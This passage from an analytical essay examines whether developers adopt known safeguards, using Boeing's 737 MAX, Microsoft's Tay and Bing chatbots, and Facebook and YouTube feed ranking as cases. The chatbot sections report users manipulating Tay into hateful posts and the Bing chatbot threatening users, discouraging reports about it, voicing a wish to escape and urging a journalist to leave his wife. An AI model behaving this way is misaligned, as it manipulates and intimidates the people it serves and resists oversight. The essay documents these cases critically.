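The FAA later said that its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to supply a working one because it was part of the approved design. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and pilots who didn't know about MCAS might not have connected a sensor warning with a falling nose. It could have been more useful the day before the Lion Air crash, by pointing mechanics toward the sensor they had just installed.

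Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence against the argument from developer competence. A software repair takes time and testing, but Boeing had already written a notice and could have sent it with almost no effort or expense. For more than a year, the company knew that a standard safety feature was missing and let its customers believe they had it.

### The FAA and the work it delegated

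The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft's design meet FAA requirements. These employees know the aircraft well, but they have to judge their own employer's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Authorized representatives raised or received several of the warnings about MCAS. One asked about single sensor failures in 2015, and a representative gave another warning after the 2016 test flight. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator test, and one agreed to postpone repairing the alert. The House committee found no evidence that the representatives passed any of this on to the FAA, though it acknowledged that not every such omission broke the rules.

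The FAA also made serious mistakes. Its offices shared information poorly, and its managers sometimes overruled its technical experts in Boeing's favor. After the Lion Air crash, the agency deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft of its emergency instructions to airlines. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate covered decades of flying, so the FAA was counting on no crash happening in the months before the fix, but the Ethiopian aircraft crashed three months later.

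### Boeing's defense

People outside Boeing also contributed to the crashes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine factors, including maintenance and the crew's actions. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they considered Boeing the catalyst but concluded that the Lion Air disaster would not have occurred without the other factors. Photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair turned out to show a different aircraft.

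Maintenance is a weaker explanation for the second crash. The Ethiopian investigators' interim report identified no known technical problems with the aircraft before the flight, and its left sensor began giving false readings only after a normal takeoff. The captain had not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, but he had flown 737s for more than 5,500 hours. Redundancy exists because mechanics and pilots make mistakes, so those mistakes don't justify leaving it out.

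The claim that the MAX complied with FAA rules is a better defense against punishment than against the criticism here, because the argument from developer competence is supposed to hold even where no rule requires a company to act. If a compliant design could lead to two crashes for nearly the same reason, the rules also protected passengers less than they had reason to expect.

### The redesign and the cost

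Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing said the new version of MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes so hard that pilots can't override it with the control column. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training. World of Aviation reported that the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors before the aircraft could return to service. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months.

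The roughly $20 billion in direct costs that Carlsmith cites far exceeds the Southwest discount, which would have cost Boeing at most about $400 million. If avoiding simulator training saved Boeing only the discount, the risk made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 2 percent. Boeing actually saved more, because other airlines also wanted to avoid simulators, but this hardly changes the conclusion. Boeing's managers probably thought a disaster was too unlikely to weigh in this way, and the goal of avoiding simulator training gave them a reason not to examine the risk closely.

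The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA, not its choice to use one sensor. In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021) quotes a department official as saying that employees had chosen "profit over candor". Forkner's lawyers denied that he had misled regulators, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

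Boeing accepted responsibility for the employees' conduct and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total, with $1.77 billion going to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families (AINonline, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021).

In May 2024, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. The department then agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, partly because a jury might have acquitted the company. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

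Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on March 31, 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026) and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026). The charge remains dismissed, but the Justice Department can bring it back if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

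The lead petitioner, Naoise Connolly Ryan, lost her husband in the Ethiopian crash. Boeing admitted full responsibility for that crash at a civil trial in August 2026 (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The Chicago jury awarded her family $29 million.

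## Microsoft's chatbots Tay in 2016 and Bing in 2023

Microsoft had almost seven years to learn from one failed chatbot launch before its next, while Boeing had less than five months between its two crashes. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was posting racist messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. In February 2023, Microsoft added a far more capable chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist.

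The two launches are a weak test of how careful developers are, because little was at stake beyond embarrassment, but a better test of whether developers learn from their mistakes, as Pinker and LeCun expect them to.

### How Tay took material from its users

*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit unveiled Tay on March 23, 2016. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman and was meant to amuse people. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft trained it on anonymized public data and had it record its conversations so that it could adapt its speech to each person. Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it.

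Users could tell Tay to repeat a sentence, and Neowin reports that some of these "repeat after me" posts were shockingly hateful. This required no machine learning, since Tay just published the user's words from Microsoft's account. Users could also influence what Tay wrote by itself. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting offensive remarks and then generating its own.

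Within a day, Tay had used racial slurs, denied the Holocaust and called feminism a cancer. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is more than one tweet a second, too many for Microsoft staff to check before they appeared, so any safeguards had to work automatically.

Tay had some protection. In a blog post on March 25, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized and wrote that his team had built in filters, studied how different groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it under a range of conditions. He said they had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this particular attack, and he accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. Lee didn't explain exactly what the oversight was, so it is hard to say how much work avoiding it would have taken.

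### Whether Microsoft should have known in 2016

The best argument that Tay's designers made an honest error in a new kind of product is that Microsoft had already run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for two years without this kind of trouble. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that millions of people talked to XiaoIce, which was released in China in 2014, and that many confided in it about heartbreak or losing a job. Microsoft had also tested Tay for abuse, and it faced users who were deliberately working together to break the chatbot.

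The excuse is weaker than it looks because XiaoIce had a different audience. It ran on Weibo, a Chinese social network subject to state censorship, where people have good reason to be careful about what they post. Motherboard complained at the time that Microsoft seemed to have overlooked that Twitter is often a hub for abusive language. It took no knowledge of machine learning to foresee that some Twitter users would abuse an account that published whatever they dictated.

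Lee's own account also shows that Microsoft expected abuse. Microsoft knew about automatic filtering of a chatbot's posts, the general safeguard, because it had installed some filters. But it let Tay repeat users' words without a filter that covered this obvious trick. Adding such a filter, or leaving the feature out until there was one, would probably have required little effort, as would a week of trials with testers whose only job was to make Tay say something vile.

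Still, no published message shows a Microsoft engineer warning about this trick before launch, whereas Boeing's employees did warn about the single sensor. Without such evidence, the most reasonable reading is that Microsoft failed to foresee the trick, though it easily could have. Tay is mainly evidence that developers don't always know which safeguards their systems need, but it does little to show that they knowingly leave out necessary ones.

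After Tay, Microsoft could no longer claim to be unaware of hostile users. In February 2023, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called the episode a catalyzing event, according to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023). Scott said that Microsoft had to solve "all of these problems" to avoid similar mistakes.

### What Microsoft had learned by 2023

Bing's chatbot had much better protection than Tay. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work, says that the two companies began testing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. They used red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and first tested the model with no added safeguards. Other testers then tested the Bing product itself in several rounds.

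Microsoft also added classifiers, programs that flag harmful text so that Bing can withhold it or change the subject. The company wrote standing instructions for the model, which it called a metaprompt. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, and at first Microsoft admitted only people from a waiting list.

The design also removed Tay's worst weakness. To write a reply, the model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and some search results. One user's insults could influence the rest of that user's conversation, but Bing did not repeat them to other users or post them publicly. An analyst quoted by O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*, expected new technology to reduce the problems that had ruined Tay, and he was right about this one.

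But Bing still picked up its tone from whoever was talking to it. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of the questions, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Very long conversations could also confuse it about which question it was answering. In a long conversation, more of the text the model received came from the conversation itself, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. If these were angry or amorous, the next reply was likely to be as well.

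### The sequence from the first trials to the turn limit

Some of the events before and after the launch are well established, while others depend on a single witness or on unnamed sources.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chat feature in India, code-named Sydney | Microsoft's statement |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI start testing GPT-4 | Microsoft's account |
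| 2022 | Bing gives some users in India results from an early GPT-4, without a prior safety review | Microsoft's admission in 2024, after a denial |
| November 23, 2022 | A user in India complains about hostile replies | Post on Microsoft's forum; journalists could not verify the replies it quotes |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI warns Microsoft against rushing | Press report |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing as a limited preview | Microsoft's announcement |
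| February 14, 2023 | The chatbot tells the journalist Kevin Roose that it loves him | Roose's published account |
| February 17, 2023 | Microsoft limits conversations to five turns | Microsoft's announcement |

### The complaint from India

A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum under the title *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Gupta wrote that the chatbot had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied, "You cannot report me to anyone," and then, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023), in a piece with the same title, quotes another reply from the thread: "I do not need or want your feedback."

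Other people reported similar problems. Futurism found an exchange dated December 5 in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused a user who named Elon Musk of spreading disinformation. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, quotes a forum user who wrote, "I think this bot either needs to be removed or fixed completely." A Microsoft customer service representative who replied in the thread didn't seem to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was an issue with Bing.

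Nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed that the quoted replies are genuine, but their date is good evidence that they are. The posts appeared more than two months before the launch, so the users could not have copied the replies from the later news stories, which they closely resemble. Rubino, in *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, notes that the trouble came after a long chat and that the user had provoked the chatbot. This makes the complaint more informative, because Microsoft blamed the same two things in February.

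Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In another part of the message, quoted in a newsletter by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, Parakhin called the problem "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues. He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

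Parakhin may well have been sincere, since executives don't usually read support forums. But Microsoft owned the forum and was running the trial to collect feedback, so it had a way to learn about the fault and failed to use it. The person who answered the complaint apparently had nowhere to send it. Boeing's chief engineer also said he had not heard of the warnings about MCAS, but engineers there had at least discussed the danger among themselves.

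### OpenAI's reported warning

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training, and that Microsoft went ahead (summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* adds that OpenAI specifically warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

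If the report is right, OpenAI's warning is the strongest evidence against Microsoft. OpenAI had built the model, knew it better than anyone, and had a financial interest in the launch going well. The warning was also specific enough to act on, although "inaccurate or bizarre" could cover almost any language model error. A warning about invented facts would not have led Microsoft to expect threats.

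A warning in early 2023 left Microsoft at most five weeks before the February 7 launch, so following the advice and doing much more training would probably have meant postponing it. However, the account of this warning concerns private discussions between two companies, so it is weaker evidence than the forum posts or Microsoft's own statements.

### The launch

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, one day after Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, which it initially opened only to "trusted testers." Bing was a distant second to Google in search, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly enjoyed the competition. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said in an interview quoted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023).

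Problems appeared as soon as people on the waiting list got access. By February 15, the programmer Simon Willison had collected enough examples to call the product possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far (Willison, 2023, *Bing*). His post takes its title from one of the chatbot's replies, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." Daily Maverick (2023) reports that the chatbot threatened to kill a professor at the Australian National University and tried to persuade another user that the year was still 2022.

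The best-known conversation took place on February 14. Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours with the chatbot, deliberately testing its limits, and came away "deeply unsettled". It called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him, and tried to convince him to leave his wife.

The chatbot had no means of carrying out these threats. A lonely or disturbed user might have been more upset by them than a columnist was, but there is no sign that anyone was harmed. The incident matters, though it was not a near-disaster, because Microsoft had released one of the most capable models of its time to the public and was surprised within a week by how it behaved.

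### Why a cheap limit was missing

Scott told Roose on Wednesday, February 15, that Microsoft might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the limit to that Friday, February 17, ten days after the launch. After five turns, each made up of one question and one answer, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation so that it would not affect the model's answers.

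The limit prevented the long conversations in which the fault arose, so the chatbot could not get into a two-hour argument with anyone. Microsoft did not have to retrain the model or write a better definition of rudeness. The change was also quick and had little effect on most users. In the announcement, another post under the heading *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

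However, some people missed the longer chats and protested on social media, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that the company soon allowed six turns per conversation and 60 a day. By March 8 the limit had risen to ten turns per conversation, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft had noticed the trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, so an initial limit of ten might have been enough, and it would have inconvenienced even fewer people than the limit of five did.

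Microsoft probably didn't launch without a limit on conversation length in order to keep people on Bing. In its post about the first week, the company wrote that it "didn't fully envision" people chatting for social entertainment, and a company is unlikely to leave out a safeguard to protect a use it hasn't thought of.

A more plausible explanation is that Microsoft built and tested the chatbot as a search engine. People ask a search engine a question, perhaps follow it up once or twice, and leave. Testers could find plenty of dangerous instructions, hate speech and false facts in a few turns, and Parakhin's description of the team's priorities suggests that they were looking for these. Apparently, nobody was assigned to check whether the chatbot stayed polite over hours of conversation. Microsoft wrote in its safety account that it learned about the effects of very long chats "during the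 preview period".

Time pressure may have made this gap harder to notice, but it explains why Microsoft didn't look for the fault better than why it didn't fix it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the limit took the company about two days to introduce and would not have delayed the launch much.

The turn limit is therefore a doubtful example of a known safeguard. There is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft proposed it before February 7, or that other chatbot makers routinely used one. Two inexpensive precautions are better examples. Microsoft knew from Tay that it should test how a chatbot responds to provocation, and it knew that it should read the feedback from its own trial.

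### The defense that some faults appear only in public

Microsoft did not treat the episode as a failure. Scott told Roose that their exchange was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and said of the faults, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." Nadella had made the same argument at the launch, saying that it was important to develop AI in line with human preferences and social norms, and that "you're not going to do that in a lab". After Tay, Lee had written that getting AI right requires working with many people, often in public.

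This argument is serious because millions of people will try things that no team of testers would think of, and those who built a product tend to use it as they intended. Testers also can't settle among themselves how playful or blunt a chatbot should be, since that is partly a matter of opinion, and Microsoft needed to find out what its users wanted. The company started with a limited preview, tried the product with people in 169 countries, and fixed the worst problem in ten days. LeCun would probably think the process worked, since he asks only that developers notice and correct their mistakes.

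In *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects to testing products "in the wild" instead of keeping them in the lab until they are fully tested and made safe. That standard is too strict, because nobody can fully test a system that will answer any question in any language. The real issue is which faults a developer could reasonably have found before release.

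Scott's "impossible" is too strong for this fault. Roose found it in one evening by talking to the chatbot for two hours and steering it toward uncomfortable subjects. Any tester could have done the same. Microsoft also had ways of simulating conversations. Its safety account describes a system in which one program plays the user and talks to Bing, while GPT-4 checks the transcripts for harmful content. Microsoft published this account in April, and it isn't clear how much of the system existed in February. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had built special measurement tools before the launch.

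The November 2022 complaint is harder to fit into the defense. It partly supports Scott and Nadella, because an ordinary user found the fault in a public trial rather than in a laboratory. But Microsoft then had 76 days to act before the launch. Learning from public use requires someone to collect the reports, recognize a serious one, and tell the people who can change the product. In India, this process failed at the first step, collecting the reports. Microsoft was in a poor position to argue that a larger public trial was the only way to learn when it had missed what this one could have taught it.

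Microsoft's main reply is that the trials in India tested a different product. A spokesperson said that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", and that the results had informed its work on the new Bing. If that is right, the fault seen in November would not necessarily have recurred in February, and fixing the old model might not have fixed the new one.

The reply undermines Parakhin's explanation for his surprise, which was that the chatbot had run for a year without trouble. If the earlier models were so different that complaints about them were weak evidence about the new Bing, then a year without complaints was equally weak evidence. It would have been sensible to test the new model for the old fault.

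The defense also depends on mistakes being small and easy to undo. When Microsoft shortened Bing's conversations on a Friday, it could be confident that nothing irreversible had happened earlier that week, but it had less reason to be confident beforehand because it did not know what it would find.

### GPT-4 in India without a safety review

Microsoft's statement about earlier models turned out to be incomplete. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the approval of the deployment safety board. The board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Roose (2024), the journalist who had talked to Sydney, published the allegation in the New York Times.

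A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied the story, saying that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself, saying that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand, though it approved the tests later. Early copies of the article, such as the NZ Herald's, contain only the denial, so some readers may still believe that Microsoft disputes the story.

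Microsoft has not said exactly when this test took place or which users it included. The evidence doesn't show whether the chatbot that insulted Gupta was running on GPT-4 or on an older model, as Microsoft's first statement implies. If it was GPT-4, the defense that the Indian complaint concerned an outdated system is wrong.

Kokotajlo also said that the safety board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release. If true, this would be more damaging, because the warnings would have reached people with the authority to act. It would also contradict Parakhin's account that there was no negative feedback. But Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Shaw's correction covers only the use of GPT-4 and the missing review.

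The review was already a known safeguard when Microsoft ran the Indian test without it. Microsoft told the British government in October 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021, well ahead of any regulation, and had applied them to GPT-4.

It is less clear who decided this. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that someone at Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. The Bing team may instead have considered a small experiment too minor to need approval, and Shaw's mistaken denial suggests that even Microsoft's headquarters did not have a clear record of what Bing had tested. Either way, the company treated the test as less than a release, although members of the public in India received GPT-4's answers.

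A review might not have caught the fault. Shaw said a predecessor of the safety board had examined and approved the version Microsoft launched in early 2023, which told Roose to leave his wife.

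## Feed ranking at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook and YouTube use ranking software to choose which posts and videos each person sees first. Users can't tell what a different system would have shown them, so faults in a feed are harder to notice than Bing's misbehavior, which was obvious to anyone and led Microsoft to shorten the chatbot's conversations ten days after launch. LeCun saw Facebook's decision to stop maximizing clicks as reassuring evidence that a company could correct a badly chosen objective. In January 2018, Facebook changed its objective again, and its own researchers soon warned that the new one rewarded outrage.

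### How the 2018 formula ranked posts

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before, according to internal documents seen by Metz, a CNN Business reporter. The company responded with a new measure called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that contact with friends was better for well-being than passively watching videos.

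Zuckerberg's public explanation left out a business motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

Ranking software of this kind estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by the number of points for that reaction, then adds up the results:

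$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight in points. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Hagey and Horwitz describe a point system in which a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments, depending on length.

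Suppose the software is ranking two posts for the same user, one about a library reopening and an insulting one about immigration. The probabilities below are invented, but the point values are as reported.

| Reaction | Points | Library post | Immigration post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% × 1 = 0.20 | 5% × 1 = 0.05 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% × 5 = 0.05 | 3% × 5 = 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% × 30 = 0.30 | 5% × 30 = 1.50 |
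| Score | | 0.55 | 1.70 |

The user is four times as likely to like the library post, but the immigration post scores three times as high because it is more likely to start an argument. Under the reported weights, a furious comment counts as much as a kind one.

In the real formula, Facebook also multiplied the points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If the library post came from a close friend, a multiplier of a little over three would put it back on top. So the formula could favor posts from friends, as Zuckerberg had promised, but it could also favor divisive posts.

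Another term, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose each reshare of the immigration post would add another 20 points, and each reshare of the library post 5. The immigration post would then score 2.30 and the library post 0.60. Removing the downstream term would narrow the gap but leave the immigration post first, because most of its lead comes from comments.

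### What Facebook's researchers found

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned, before the 2018 change, that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Researchers later reported this kind of problem.

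Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a news story linked by Canal Meio that the company tested several versions of the new ranking before launch and did significant research. But a test that mainly measured engagement could easily have missed the problem, because an argument in the comments would have counted as a success.

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That fall, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a financial interest, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry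 users more reach, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

The most worrying reports came from politics. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These were the parties' own accounts, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning.

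In Spain, the risk protection firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political debate rose by 43 percent in 15 months. This is weaker evidence of the effect of ranking than it seems, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking system.

The change also had benefits. Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that Facebook did not understand how the change might backfire. That may explain why Facebook launched the change, but not what it did after its researchers reported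 the problem.

### Which remedies Facebook accepted

In April 2019, a data scientist proposed that Facebook limit "deep reshares", in which a post reaches people who neither know nor follow the person who wrote it. Other researchers later focused on the downstream term. Early tests showed that reducing its influence on civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

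In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the remedy to other content. She told colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She summarized his condition as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The safeguard was clearly known, and the chief executive decided to go without it. Facebook already had a working version, so the main obstacle was the risk of losing engagement rather than the engineering time. OpenAI later gave the same kind of product metric more weight than testers' doubts when it released an over-agreeable ChatGPT update in April 2025.

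Zuckerberg's condition was also flawed because it judged the remedy by the measure that Facebook's researchers had called into question. Facebook had introduced MSI to measure whether people were having worthwhile interactions, and the researchers were now saying that it counted harmful interactions as good ones. A remedy that worked would probably reduce MSI by removing some of those harmful interactions. Zuckerberg could reasonably have worried about losing good conversations too, but MSI alone could not show whether the lost interactions were good or harmful.

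Facebook later accepted some remedies. By September 2020, emoji reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, and the Washington Post reported that the angry face was the one worth 0. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits, which was close to what the researchers had been telling the company since 2019.

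Backstrom also argued that people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone is right about the history, but Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the formula made things worse.

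### The measures for the 2020 election

Facebook prepared a set of emergency restrictions, called "break the glass" measures, for the 2020 US election. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that, according to an internal spreadsheet, the company rolled back as many as 22 of them at some point after the vote. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* reports that several of them applied to Facebook groups. One froze comments on some group posts, and another stopped groups from adding terms to their names that were meant to delegitimize the election result.

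On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Facebook users were reporting posts for inciting violence at about seven times the hourly rate of the week before. The company's managers met that day and approved more restrictions, but Fortune (2021) reports that rioters had already entered the building.

Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, accused Facebook of switching the measures off "to prioritize growth over safety". In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Facebook said it had introduced the measures in response to signals such as spikes in reported content, turned some off gradually as those signals returned to normal, and kept many in place until the inauguration.

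Facebook's explanation is plausible for restrictions such as freezing comments, which also silence harmless people. It is less convincing about the risk, because the transfer of power was not over and groups claiming that Trump had won were still growing. Facebook's internal review concluded that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network". This points more to the company misjudging the danger than to knowingly accepting it. NPR (2021) also reports that the danger became clear to Facebook only after the riot.

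No evidence shows that keeping all 22 measures would have prevented the attack. Organizers also used other sites, and Trump had called his supporters to Washington.

### YouTube's turn to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favored videos that got many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube then made watch time its main measure, reasoning that people stop watching a video that disappoints them. This reduced that kind of deception, but watch time can still favor false videos that hold people's attention, such as those promoting conspiracy theories.

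Susan Wojcicki, who took over YouTube in 2014, embraced a target of one billion hours of viewing a day, which YouTube reached in October 2016. Bloomberg concluded in a 2019 investigation that the pursuit of viewing time and similar measures had left Wojcicki and other executives "unable or unwilling" to respond to employees' warnings about extreme or misleading videos. Bloomberg spoke to 20 current and former employees, according to TechSpot.

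In 2016, YouTube rejected an employee's proposal to stop recommending videos that were troubling but did not break its rules. The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement* lists two more suggestions that YouTube declined. One was to fill the YouTube Kids app only with videos hand-picked by staff. The other was to limit recommendations on the trending page to trusted news sources, after a video there claimed that survivors of the Parkland school shooting were actors.

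Choosing every children's video by hand would have shrunk the app enormously, and restricting the trending page to established news outlets would have excluded many honest amateurs. The 2016 proposal was much milder, because people could still have found the videos by searching the site.

In January 2019, YouTube said it would reduce recommendations of "borderline content", videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a miracle cure. Human reviewers rated sample videos, and YouTube used the ratings to train software to recognize similar ones. By December, the company reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers did not subscribe to.

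That figure is YouTube's own, and outsiders couldn't check which videos the company had counted. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, used their own classifier and found a smaller fall of about 40 percent in conspiracy recommendations. Even this estimate shows a substantial effect, though Chaslot had become a critic of YouTube after working on its recommendations. The employee who made the original proposal said YouTube had been "deeply wrong" to ignore it.

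YouTube disputed Bloomberg's account. A spokesperson, quoted in Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well*, said that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". If that is right, executives had little engagement to gain from recommending these videos, but they would also have lost little by adopting the safeguard in 2016. The better defense is that YouTube needed software that could reliably identify borderline videos among billions, and the published accounts don't establish whether it could have built that by 2016.

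### Evidence that ranking changes people's views

The leaked memos support the claim that Facebook's formula changed what people saw, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed what people believed or how they felt about their opponents. Researchers need experiments that give similar people different feeds to measure those effects.

The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, with the cooperation of their parent company, which was renamed Meta in 2021. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did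 not change significantly.

In a companion study, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), the team removed reshared posts from the feeds of some Facebook users. This was similar to the change Facebook's data scientists had wanted, but went further. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their polarization did not measurably change.

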